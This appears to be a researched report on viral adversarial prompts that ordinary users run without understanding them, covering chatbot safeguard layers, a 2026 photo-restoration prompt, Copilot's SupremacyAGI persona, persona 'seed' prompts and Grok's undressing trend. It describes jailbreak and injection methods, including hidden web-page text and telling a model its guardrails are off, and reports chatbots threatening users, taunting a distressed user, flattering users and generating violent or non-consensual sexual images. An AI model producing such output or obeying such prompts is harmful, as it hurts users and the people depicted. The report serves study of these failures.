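# When Adversarial Prompts Go Viral and Ordinary Users Run Them Unknowingly

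## What it means to run an adversarial prompt unknowingly

A prompt is the text, with any attached files, that a person gives an AI model. An adversarial prompt makes the model do something its maker tried to prevent or never planned for. People have written and shared such prompts since around the time OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. An early one that circulated widely, "Do Anything Now", told ChatGPT to play a character without rules.

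The person who writes an adversarial prompt usually knows what it is for, but once it is shared, someone who copies it from a TikTok caption may know only that other people got a funny answer. The company's logs look much the same in both cases, with an account, some text and a reply.

### The layers of safeguard

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving prohibited output. Consumer chatbots use several at once, and each works from different information. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the company's preparations for releasing its Astra model, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection. The classifiers are filters that sort material into allowed and disallowed. They can check either the request or the output, so an ordinary user faces four layers: trained refusal, a filter on the request, a filter on the output, and action against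 the account.

Refusal is trained into the model itself. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the model should refuse to provide instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully help someone commit violence, but should still discuss violence for historical or educational reasons, without operational detail. The model draws that line using the conversation so far and anything the product has stored from earlier chats. Pasted text doesn't reliably show who wrote it or how many other people have recently entered it.

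A request filter has to predict what the model will produce, because it runs before there is any output to inspect. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety documentation for an image generator the company released in September 2026, describes two such checks. First, a language model compares each request with policy and refuses those that break it. A separate monitor then examines all text and images entering the generator. The system also analyses images and text together, since an innocuous photo and an innocuous sentence can combine into a malicious edit.

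An output filter checks what the model has produced. In OpenAI's image system, the same monitor checks the final picture before the user gets it. This layer is best placed to help someone who does not know what a prompt will produce, because it can catch an innocent-sounding request that leads to a bad result. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, notes that coded language, metaphors and substitutions can get past a filter that sees only the output, and that a segment of an answer can look benign in isolation. The paper proposes an "exchange classifier", which first assesses the request alone and then assesses the output in light of that request as it is generated.

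OpenAI tested its whole image system on prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% got a forbidden picture through. These shares vary a lot by subject, and for sexual content only 10.4% ended in a safe picture while the filters blocked 89.1%. OpenAI warns that the figures do not show how often such prompts turn up in real traffic. They are also a poor guide to a viral prompt, because the test averages over a fixed set of prompts, most of which fail, whereas people on social media share the ones that worked for somebody.

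Action against accounts comes last and draws on the most information. OpenAI's help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that automated tools scan prompts, replies and uploads. The usual response is a warning or a block. OpenAI may also stop a user from sharing the chat, though the user can still share screenshots, and it bans accounts only "in a very limited set of circumstances". When the automated tools flag an account or a conversation, trained reviewers can look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time. OpenAI keeps people in the process because automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Reviewers therefore have the best chance of working out what a user meant, but they usually see the conversation after the user has received the answer.

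An account's record can also affect the first layer. OpenAI says in its safety overview of Astra that it trained the model to refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. If a careless paste were enough to put someone in that group, Astra could refuse that person's later, innocent requests. OpenAI does not say how often a single prompt has that effect, or whether it ever does.

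Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts between July and December 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans. Those bans cover every kind of policy violation, so the total doesn't measure how many were for jailbreaks, or how many of those users ran one by mistake. The reversals are also a poor measure of mistaken bans, since only about 3% of the bans were appealed.

### Jailbreaks, edge cases and injections

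A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. That output need not be dangerous. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, reports that Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted ChatGPT to predict the winner of the American college basketball tournament. When the chatbot resisted, Riedl used a jailbreak, and ChatGPT picked Gonzaga University, which did not win.

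An edge-case prompt puts the model in a situation its makers did not foresee, without asking for anything prohibited, and the result is strange or sometimes harmful. The Daily Dot's *TikTok's favorite new trend?* describes a TikTok account named "ChatGPT says stuff" that in May 2025 began posting videos in which absurd requests made ChatGPT's voice feature stutter, fall silent and babble. A filter that looks for forbidden requests would not catch these prompts, because no rule forbids asking a chatbot for something silly.

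In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email, so that the model serves that person instead of its user. Riedl supplied a harmless example of this too. He added white text to the white background of his own web page, where a program could read it but a casual visitor could not. The text listed Roko's Basilisk, an evil AI from a well-known thought experiment, among his "notable friends." A day or two later, according to Metz, Microsoft's Bing chatbot named Roko as one of Riedl's friends. This is a mild case because Riedl planted a false fact rather than an instruction, but a hidden instruction would reach the model the same way.

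In practice, users rely on jailbreaks to get around the model maker's rules, while outsiders rely on injections to override the user's wishes. A copied prompt can blur this distinction, because a user who pastes in a long text without reading it is giving the model an outsider's instructions.

### Author, sharer and runner

An adversarial prompt has an author who writes it, sharers who pass it on, and runners who enter it into a model. One person can fill all three roles. Alex Albert, a computer science student, came close in early 2023 with the website Jailbreak Chat. Albert wrote jailbreaks, collected others from Reddit and similar forums, posted both, and used them. Visitors could add their own prompts, try other people's, and vote them up or down based on how well they worked. A visitor who only tried the prompts was just a runner, and did not need to know why the wording worked.

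Safeguards mostly affect the person who runs the prompt, because its author may have tested it months earlier on another company's model and a sharer may never have run it at all. A ban for running a viral prompt therefore tends to fall on the person who understood it least, though someone who runs many jailbreaks will also stand out in the logs. In 2023 OpenAI told Metz that it would warn, suspend or possibly ban a person who "continuously" tried prompts that violated its policies, and repeated attempts are at least some evidence of intent.

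Runners also differ in what they know. Four states cover most of the ground:

- The runner wants the prohibited result. The prompt is a tool, and it makes little difference that somebody else made it.
- The runner knows the prompt is a trick and is curious whether it works. Albert told Metz that getting a refused question answered felt "like a video game", as if he had unlocked the next level. Jenna Burrell, research director at the institute Data & Society, saw mostly "playful hacker behavior" in that community.
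- The runner thinks the prompt is a harmless joke. Nobody has lied about it. The runner has seen other people's results and wants one too.
- Somebody has deceived the runner about what the text does, for instance by presenting a jailbreak as a way to get better answers.

An unwitting runner does not know that the prompt defeats a safeguard, or does not know what it will produce. People who are deceived into running the prompt fit this definition fully, as do people who mistake it for a harmless joke. People who run it out of curiosity fit partly, because they know they are getting around a rule but may not know what the prompt will produce. People who want the prohibited result do not fit.

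These states describe a person at one moment and can change quickly. Someone who pastes a prompt as a joke and gets a disturbing answer has learned what the prompt can produce, so pasting it again is a different act. A record of only the first paste cannot show whether that person would have pasted it again.

### The "fake goodbye" trend, and why people copy prompts

Most viral prompts don't bypass any safeguards. In a typical example from the autumn of 2026, users tell ChatGPT that they are about to delete the app, then post a screenshot of the reply. According to The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026), the chatbot answered with a farewell built from the dates, events and small shared habits it had stored about the user. The creator Alexandra Cross popularized the format with a TikTok video captioned "How could I ever delete this app????", and one repost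 on X passed 14 million views.

In one widely shared version, the reply recalled months of chats about a pregnancy, a newborn's sleep, research on bottles, trouble at work and abandoned recipes. It ended with "If you ever redownload me, I'll be here waiting. Love you, friend." The user had not asked it to express affection. The News International connects the reply to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and please. Some commenters were uneasy that an app seemed to be competing with a baby for a mother's attention.

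Several features of this trend would matter if a more harmful prompt spread the same way. People mainly shared a screenshot and the gist of the trick, which anyone could reword, so companies had no single text to recognise. Each reply drew on the user's own history, so someone else's result was only a rough guide to what a user would get. People who posted their replies published details of their private lives along with the joke.

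IBTimes UK's *Alexandra Cross' 'Goodbye to ChatGPT' Goes Viral* (2026) reports that some viewers took the video for a sincere farewell until Cross explained that it was a joke. The misunderstanding did no harm, but the prompt was only one sentence long, and its meaning was plain to anyone who had seen the trend before. A page of dense instructions would be much harder for a stranger to understand.

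People routinely copy prompts in this way. In December 2025, TikTok users were asking ChatGPT for the most ridiculous thing they had asked it that year, according to The Daily Dot's *Women are asking ChatGPT to reveal their most unhinged question of 2025*. A year later, people were asking it to mock them based on their past conversations, as Kumar (2026) describes in *ChatGPT Roast Trend*. Between the two trends, people turned present-day photos into 1980s snapshots, using prompts that newspapers supplied. Hindustan Times' *5 viral ChatGPT 1980s prompts* (2026) offered five. Sakshi Post's *Instagram Viral 80s Photo Trend* (2026) told readers to open ChatGPT, upload a clear photo of their face, paste the prompt provided and wait. Free Press Journal's *How To Create Your Own 1980s AI Photo Using ChatGPT* explained how to join in and noted that politicians, cricketers and film stars featured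 in the trend.

The companies also encourage people to copy prompts. OpenAI lists "shared prompts" among the new features of ChatGPT Images 2.5. A person who pastes a stranger's text into a chatbot is doing what the newspaper, the celebrity and the product have all suggested, so copying is very weak evidence of the person's purpose. The request's appearance doesn't help much either, because a prompt to restore an old photo, like the one that spread in 2026, looks like the same kind of request as a prompt to make a new photo look old.

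One question is whether intent can still distinguish adversarial use from benign use when thousands of people enter the same words for different reasons, many with no view about safeguards. Another is what defenders, the people who design and run the safeguards, should assume about someone who enters a jailbreak: how skilled they are, how much they understand, and whether they wanted the output.

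## The photo-restoration prompt of 2026

In May and June 2026, people on X copied a short prompt for restoring an attached photo and sent it to chatbots with no photo attached. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini sometimes made a picture anyway. Many of these pictures were just strange, but some were gruesome or sexual. The prompt contained no request for such images, so even someone who read it carefully before pasting it would not have known what might come back.

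The prompt had two versions, which some press coverage confused. Members of the public shared the first. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, created the second. In *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, Mindgard says that changing "just a word or two" of the viral prompt took its images from creepy to objectionable. Most of the violent and sexual images in the news came from Mindgard's version.

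### The version people shared

A blogger had run into the same fault on 1 May with a harmless request, described in *Gemini's Nano Banana can make up context when there isn't any* (Ludditus, 2026). Ludditus asked Gemini for a childish redrawing of an attached picture, with a fat cat afraid of a mouse, but attached nothing, and Gemini drew a picture anyway. When Ludditus asked why it had given no warning, Gemini replied that it should have requested the photo first.

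TechNews' *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* (2026), an article from a Taiwanese technology site, reports that the viral wording also tells the model to simply fix the photo, without asking questions or requesting another upload. This probably explains much of the result, because the right reply to a missing photo is to ask for it, and the user has forbidden that. Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* also attributes the results to the combination of an order to create an image and a ban on questions.

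The language model may then pass the job to the image generator with only a few words about restoring a photo. Ludditus had supplied a cat and a mouse, but the viral prompt supplied no subject, so the generator could draw nearly anything that might pass for a photograph. This hypothesis doesn't explain why so many of the results were frightening rather than dull.

It is not clear who wrote the prompt. Android Authority says that the X user Kris Kashtanova "seems to have" discovered the glitch, and credits the technology site Digital Trends. It gives no date for Kashtanova's post, which must have gone up by 7 June, when Digital Trends covered the prompt. But Mindgard says it was already testing a viral prompt in early May. Either Kashtanova posted the prompt about a month before the press noticed, or it was already circulating when Kashtanova shared it, in which case its author is unknown.

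The prompt probably reached a large audience around 6 June, at least a month after Mindgard first saw it. Digital Trends' *I asked ChatGPT to restore an image* (2026) appeared on 7 June, with a headline reporting that ChatGPT had produced a naked man with a fish head. TechNews followed a day later, apparently working from Digital Trends, and called the pictures users were posting bizarre and surreal.

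### Android Authority's tests

Android Authority tried the prompt on 8 June. ChatGPT kept answering that there was no image, even when the writer insisted there was. The writer then uploaded a blank white picture and asked ChatGPT to restore it. ChatGPT produced images that the writer called weird, "sometimes disgusting" and never really normal.

Gemini did the reverse. It returned the blank picture unchanged, which is a good answer, but freely invented images when nothing was attached. Most were weird and fairly harmless, but the third image "seemed to border on the illegal", and Android Authority decided not to publish it.

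For ordinary users, that third image is the most important result in the case. The writer made the same request that other people were copying, without telling Gemini to drop its rules, and got a picture that a technology site would not print. The evidence is thin because one writer made a handful of attempts and readers cannot judge the image for themselves. Still, it shows that the shared version could produce something seriously bad without Mindgard's changes, at least on Gemini.

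ChatGPT's refusals are harder to interpret. People replying to Kashtanova's post had got scary images from ChatGPT, so either its responses varied between attempts or OpenAI had changed something by 8 June. An early fix is possible, since Mindgard had told OpenAI about its own version in May, but a chatbot can easily give different answers to the same text.

The writer also asked both chatbots to explain their responses. ChatGPT called its picture a "hallucinated scene" and agreed that it should have said there was nothing to restore. Such explanations are poor evidence of what went wrong, because chatbots compose them afterward from the conversation.

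### Mindgard's altered version

Mindgard says its version got ChatGPT to produce images of sexual abuse, torture and maiming. Its published examples include a man sexually assaulting a woman, and a frightened woman bound and gagged in a basement. *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), an article by the security company Malwarebytes, reports that the images left Mindgard researcher Jim Nightingale in tears. Nightingale wrote that a dead woman in one of the images wasn't real but "is based on someone", or on a compilation of murdered women. This is a guess about the training data that a single generated image can't confirm.

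Accounts differ on what Mindgard changed. The company says it never requested the subject matter and told the model only that the guardrails were off and that it could generate without restriction. Malwarebytes says Mindgard persuaded ChatGPT that the original picture was extremely graphic, even when it wasn't.

This difference matters for Mindgard's most striking claim, that ChatGPT produced the material "of its own volition". If the user says that a missing photo is extremely graphic, a gory picture is a reasonable guess at what the user described, though OpenAI's filters should still have stopped it. If the user says only that there are no restrictions, gore is a much stranger result. Mindgard tested several variations, so both descriptions of the prompt may be accurate for different versions.

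On either account, the altered version is a jailbreak because Mindgard wrote it to get past the safeguards. The shared version is better described as an edge-case prompt, though it sometimes produced results as bad as a jailbreak's.

Some coverage does not clearly separate the viral prompt from Mindgard's altered version. Adepu, in *ChatGPT Investigated After Researchers Claim Simple Prompt Generated Explicit AI Images*, attributes many "highly sexualized" images to the prompt that spread on X, and says Mindgard's alterations then made the results progressively more violent. Mindgard, the better source on its own tests, calls the viral prompt's images "uncanny" and says they became objectionable only after the change. Malwarebytes also calls the viral prompt benign.

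Still, the two versions were very similar. People who share prompts often reword them to make them funnier or to get them working again, and someone could have made a similar change without meaning to get around any safeguards. There is no report that this happened, or that Mindgard's version went viral.

Mindgard sells independent AI testing, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. Its article opens by inviting companies with an AI product to get in touch, lists the need for independent testing among its main lessons, and closes by offering a free risk checklist. This is a reason to be careful with its interpretations, such as the claim that ChatGPT "showed a preference" for degrading images. Mindgard chose which images to describe and does not say how many attempts they took. Its commercial interest does not suggest that the images are fake, especially as OpenAI responded by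 adding safeguards.

### OpenAI's new safeguards

The BBC reported Mindgard's findings on 18 June. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian news story from the same day, OpenAI said it had investigated "this trend" and added more safeguards against this type of prompt.

The reports differ on whether GPT-5.4 was the latest version of ChatGPT. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) calls it the latest, while InternetUA calls it the second most recent. Both outlets were retelling the BBC's story, and InternetUA is probably right, because a writer in a hurry is more likely to drop a qualification than to invent one. GPT-5.4 is only part of the system. The pictures probably came from ChatGPT Images 2.0, a new image generator whose safety documentation OpenAI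 had published on 21 April, though the news stories don't name it.

The sources also disagree about the order of events. Malwarebytes dates Mindgard's write-up to 22 June, says that OpenAI had apparently not answered Mindgard's report by then, and adds that OpenAI responded to the BBC "afterwards". But InternetUA quoted OpenAI's response on 18 June, so the public statement came before the write-up. OpenAI may still have left Mindgard's report unanswered, even though it had replied to the BBC.

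Researchers soon got past the new safeguards. InternetUA's story of 18 June already includes their claim that they had found other ways through. Mindgard later wrote that a minor variation of the prompt still worked, and concluded that OpenAI had added "a pretty simple classifier" without changing the model's underlying tendency. A simple classifier would fit the result, but so would a narrow round of extra refusal training. Chance may also have played a part, because a prompt that fails on one attempt can succeed on the next. The retest shows that OpenAI had not removed the problem, but Mindgard does not say how often the prompt worked before and after the change, so it is unclear how much the safeguards reduced it.

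Mindgard had been through a similar exchange with OpenAI that winter. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a way to make ChatGPT generate images of fictitious and real people in sexualised positions. The company found it on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard then adjusted the prompt and still got concerning images.

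Another fix would be to make ChatGPT ask for the missing photo. Adepu says that OpenAI is working on this but does not quote the company's statement, so the claim needs better confirmation. The idea is attractive because software can check whether a file exists without judging intent or recognising particular wording. This check would have stopped the shared version as most people ran it, but not when Android Authority attached a blank white picture. To catch that, the system would also have to detect that the picture contained nothing to restore.

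OpenAI's image filters remained vulnerable to other methods, whatever the company did about this prompt. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reported on 14 October that security researchers had found a fairly consistent way to get nude images from newer OpenAI and Google models. There is no sign that the researchers used the restoration prompt.

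### Why the request gave the filters so little to catch

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes one check on the request, one on the generator's inputs, and one on the finished picture. The later Images 2.5 documentation describes much the same checks.

The shared prompt contained very little that the first two checks could flag. Restoring a photo is a common and legitimate request, the text described no violence or nudity, and there was no uploaded picture to inspect. Android Authority's variation did include an upload, but it was a blank white rectangle, which breaks no rule. The harmful content first appeared in the finished picture, so probably only the last check could catch it.

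This is an inference from the outside, and it applies less well to Mindgard's version. Telling a model that its guardrails are off is a familiar trick, and a request filter could reasonably learn to detect it. Mindgard's prompt still got through, so the request filter probably missed something it might have caught.

OpenAI's tests give a rough idea of how much the last check can catch on its own. The company used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, as it later did with Images 2.5, but here it also counted how many policy-breaking pictures each check would have caught. It did this for both the ordinary "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before drawing.

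| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke policy | 685 | 464 |
| Image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

With both checks running, 27 of the 3,112 instant-mode pictures would have reached the user, or about 9 in every 1,000. With the image check alone, 87 would have, or about 28 in every 1,000, roughly three times as many. In thinking mode, removing the prompt check would have raised the number from 58 to 107, a little less than double.

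The comparison shows why a harmless-looking request is a problem for a system whose published results depend on two checks, each catching what the other misses. But the figures are not estimates for the viral prompt, and the image check might do better or worse on the odd, unplanned pictures that prompt produced.

The prompt may have weakened another protection in thinking mode. OpenAI says it trained this mode to turn adversarial requests into safe ones, and 6.7% of its test pictures broke policy, compared with 22.0% in instant mode. But the model has to detect a problem with a request before it can make the request safe, and a person asking for a photo repair gives little sign of one.

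The idea of restoration may have helped pictures as extreme as Mindgard's get past the image check. InternetUA notes that OpenAI's rules against erotic content and extreme violence have exceptions for some educational, historical, artistic and news contexts. A photo in need of repair sounds like something that already exists and may have historical value. If the image check takes the request into account, it might be more likely to allow a corpse in a supposedly restored photograph than in a new picture. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the exceptions would hardly cover sexual assault, so the check may simply have failed.

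### The same prompt on Grok

On 14 July Mindgard announced that its prompt also worked on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Mindgard had found this on 11 June, a week before the BBC's story, and reported it to SpaceXAI on 12 June. Mindgard says it received only an automated reply.

Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that Grok produced images of nude women and bloody body parts with little or no instruction. Mindgard thought these images were less disturbing than ChatGPT's. It compared Grok's violence to horror films and its nudity to Playboy, but thought ChatGPT's pictures looked like leaked crime-scene photos. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios the difference could come from each company's training material. Axios also thought Grok's images looked more stylised, but neither Mindgard nor Axios reports a systematic comparison.

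When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and showed Axios a video of the prompt working the previous weekend. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios. Its terms of service warn that Grok may produce sexual or violent material if users choose certain features or type suggestive or coarse language. This warning is of little use here, because the prompt that Axios reviewed never explicitly asked for such material.

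Mindgard calls its prompt "almost a skeleton key" and says it works on a variety of other models, but Grok is the only one it describes in detail. Garraghan also told Axios that the technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of real people and that he suspected more testing would turn up worse, but both claims are predictions. Mindgard tested Grok with its own prompt and variations of it, so the result is only weak evidence of what the shared version would have done there. Grok was already under scrutiny for a separate trend in which users had it undress people in photos.

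Someone joining in with a joke is unlikely to try a prompt fifty times, but a viral prompt that rarely works will still succeed for some users because so many people try it. Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt produces a forbidden picture once in every 100 attempts. A journalist who tries it five times will probably see only refusals and harmless results. If 10,000 people try it once each, about 100 of them will see a forbidden picture.

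### What the people who ran it saw and expected

The published accounts of the restoration prompt don't report how many people ran it, on which models, or how many got a harmful image. The replies to Kashtanova's post are a poor basis for estimating how often it produced harmful images. People are more likely to post a frightening picture than a message asking them to attach their photo, which makes harmful results look more common than they were. Some may also have held back the worst images, as Android Authority did, which would make harmful results look rarer.

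There is equally little evidence about what people expected. Anyone who found the prompt under Kashtanova's post could see from the replies that the results were weird and often scary, and presumably many tried it for that reason. Android Authority told readers they could try it too, but advised against it because the results "could haunt you for a long time". Readers who went ahead had been warned of something unpleasant, but it doesn't follow that they expected, let alone wanted, a picture that might be illegal.

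Other people may have had no warning. They could have copied the text from a friend without seeing any results, or written a similar prompt for a real photo and forgotten to attach it.

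## Copilot's hostile persona and Grok's undressing trend

Users in two other incidents had a better idea of what to expect than people who tried the photo-restoration prompt. In February 2024, people copied a prompt that made Microsoft's chatbot Copilot demand worship, and many of them had probably seen someone else's result first. Around New Year 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photos, and it complied. In both cases, the company later said that users had set out to get around its safeguards. That probably doesn't describe most people who ran the Copilot prompt, and most of the X users faced very few safeguards.

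### SupremacyAGI

The Copilot prompt was a short, friendly complaint. *Microsoft Copilot has alternate 'god-like' persona*, an Inquirer.net article, prints the text that people on Reddit and X were using. The user asks to keep calling the chatbot Copilot, and objects to its new name, SupremacyAGI, and to being legally required to answer its questions and worship it. The user would rather they were equals and friends. Neither the name change nor the law was real.

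Copilot sometimes answered as SupremacyAGI anyway. In one conversation, described in DailyAI's *Microsoft’s Copilot goes into God mode and it’s a little scary*, it told a user called Eric that a "Supremacy Act of 2024" made worship compulsory, and that anyone who refused was a rebel and a traitor. TweakTown's *Microsoft says its Copilot AI was exploited into demanding humans worship it* quotes a threat to hunt a user down with drones, robots and cyborgs. Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's evil twin SupremacyAGI* includes a post from 27 February headed "Sydney is back". Sydney was the erratic persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had shown a year earlier.

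The prompt probably worked because it treated the persona as already real and asked only about its name, instead of asking Copilot to play a part. A reply that fitted the user's message therefore had to come from something people were obliged to worship. This is a guess, because Microsoft's statements don't explain the fault.

Microsoft told the technology site Futurism that the behaviour was "an exploit, not a feature", and that it had added precautions and was investigating. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) quotes a longer statement that Microsoft gave Bloomberg on 28 February, in which a spokesperson blamed a small number of prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". The spokesperson said people using the service as intended would not see such replies. The Bloomberg story is about other disturbing conversations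 and doesn't mention SupremacyAGI, but Microsoft probably had that prompt in mind too, since it was spreading the same week.

"Intentionally crafted" can only describe the person who wrote the text, and even that is an assumption, because the coverage doesn't identify the author. Someone who pasted the text from Reddit didn't craft it, and had most likely seen a screenshot of a chatbot claiming to be a god and wanted one too. That motive is closer to curiosity or a joke than to an attack. Such a person was only partly unwitting, since the result was roughly what was shown in the screenshots. Someone who found the text without any screenshots would have read a plea for friendship.

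Microsoft's phrase "a small number of prompts" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because thousands of people can run the same prompt.

The label fits even worse in one conversation that Davalos and Bass describe. Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him he had a lot to live for, then suggested that perhaps he had nothing to live for, and closed with a devil emoji. Fraser denied doing anything "particularly sneaky or tricky". Even if he was testing the chatbot, a person in real distress could easily type the same question.

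In another conversation, a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot to avoid emojis because they caused "extreme pain". Copilot kept using them and said it didn't care whether the user lived or died. The Daily Dot describes the claimed harm as seizures, so either multiple versions of the prompt were circulating or one outlet paraphrased loosely. Readers can't tell from the text whether the user invented the condition as a deliberate test or really had it, in which case Copilot was taunting a vulnerable person who had asked for a small accommodation.

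Microsoft said it had strengthened its filters to detect and block such prompts. DailyAI reports that Copilot then answered questions about SupremacyAGI with a light-hearted "just kidding" response. The fix appears to target one name or one text, so Copilot might still accept a different false premise.

### Prompts that bring out a spiritual persona

SupremacyAGI was a joke that lasted about a week, but in 2025 people began sharing prompts that brought out a persona they took much more seriously. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes users who came to believe that they had "awakened" a conscious being in a chatbot, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o. Many then posted long manifestos, largely written by the chatbot, about spirals, recursion and machine consciousness.

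Some of these users also spread "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in another person's chatbot. Lopez describes most seeds as something like a jailbreak combined with a description of the desired persona, often in odd pseudocode. One user's seeds contained explicit instructions to overwrite the reader's ontology, or basic picture of what exists. A related kind of text, the "spore", stores the details of one persona so that a user can restore it later or move it to another company's model.

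Some evidence suggests that seeds work. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with one. Lopez tried several on ChatGPT 5, and they produced the right sort of persona about half the time. A commenter wrote a new seed based on the published examples and reported success with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These trials were informal and had no fixed standard for success.

The evidence that seeds caused most of the cases is much weaker. Lopez believes GPT-4o produced these personas "out of nowhere", without any special prompt. The trend also slowed in August 2025, although the seeds were still online. Lopez attributes this to OpenAI retiring GPT-4o on August 7, which would mean the model mattered more than the copied text.

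The number of cases is uncertain too. Lopez looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 specific cases. Lopez guesses that the total is between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. The search covered public posts, so it probably missed people who tried a seed, got a strange answer and didn't post about it.

Lopez calls a case "parasitic" when the persona harms the user and also gets itself spread. One commenter called the claim that most cases are "clearly" parasitic "deeply unsupported", and the claim in the essay is now only that most cases seem parasitic to Lopez. Another commenter compared the seeds to chain letters, which spread without wanting anything. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, notes that the parasite language had so far been mainly descriptive and explores what predictions follow from it. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* tells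 the same story in the first person and in nearly the same words, so it should not count as a second investigation.

Lopez says little about what users thought they were doing when they pasted a seed, as one commenter complained. A partial answer comes from a reply by someone who had used Claude through the chatbot service Poe for nearly two years, for help with autistic communication, and then received a text from something called "True Alpha Spiral" through Reddit. The writer did not know what it was, and describes ending up in dozens of Discord groups with a degree of "ai psychosis". This is a single anonymous account with no transcript, and the writer also blames Poe for switching between models. But it is a rare first-hand description of someone encountering an adversarial text without understanding it, and the harm described is much more serious than a rude reply.

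### Undressing strangers in public replies

Grok has its own account on X, and anyone can write a request to it under another person's photo. In the winter of 2025–26, it answered requests to alter a photo by posting the result as a public reply. Grok's maker, then called xAI, went by SpaceXAI for part of 2026 and is now SpaceX Super Intelligence. Requests to undress people grew throughout December 2025, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics.

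Elon Musk contributed to the trend by announcing a one-click button for editing pictures on X and, on 31 December, posting a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December.

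Users copied one another here as well, but without any special wording. In *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the trend, Bouchaud (2026) found that "her", "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were common words in the requests. In some threads, a teenager had posted a photo of herself and asked Grok for something innocent, and other users replied with requests for sexualised versions. Every request was visible along with its result, so a newcomer could see that it worked and what it did to the person in the photo.

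### The counts

Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and 20,000 images it had made from 25 December to 1 January, without selecting for content. About 8,500 users had requested the images. Bouchaud used a Google model to identify images of people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and a manual check of 100 images gave matching proportions. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, though not necessarily in minimal attire. A manual search of that group found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire.

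The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children, from 29 December to 8 January. The estimate is scaled up from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period. An AI tool identified 12,995 images in the sample as photorealistic and sexualised, a category that included people in swimwear. Of these, 101 showed children, and researchers checked by hand that the person in each was clearly under 18.

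The estimate for children rests on a small number of images. Even if the sample was random and the labels were right, sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Some later writers have presented the estimate as firmer than it is. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), for example, refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center's figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and its definition of a sexualised image is broader than many legal definitions of abuse material.

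Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images for *The New York Times*, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports a separate one-day count by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

| Count | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
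| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% of 20,000, or about 3 million in all |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |

The percentages differ partly because they are based on different definitions and dates. All four counts show that Grok was making sexualised images in enormous numbers. In Oh's comparison, the other leading websites for AI undressing averaged 79 new images an hour.

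None of these counts measures consent directly. The Center did not collect the prompts or the original photos, and says it cannot tell how many images were non-consensual or how many originals were already sexualised. Bouchaud has the best indirect evidence. About 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover every kind of request, including ordinary questions, but they make it unlikely that most people were editing photos of themselves.

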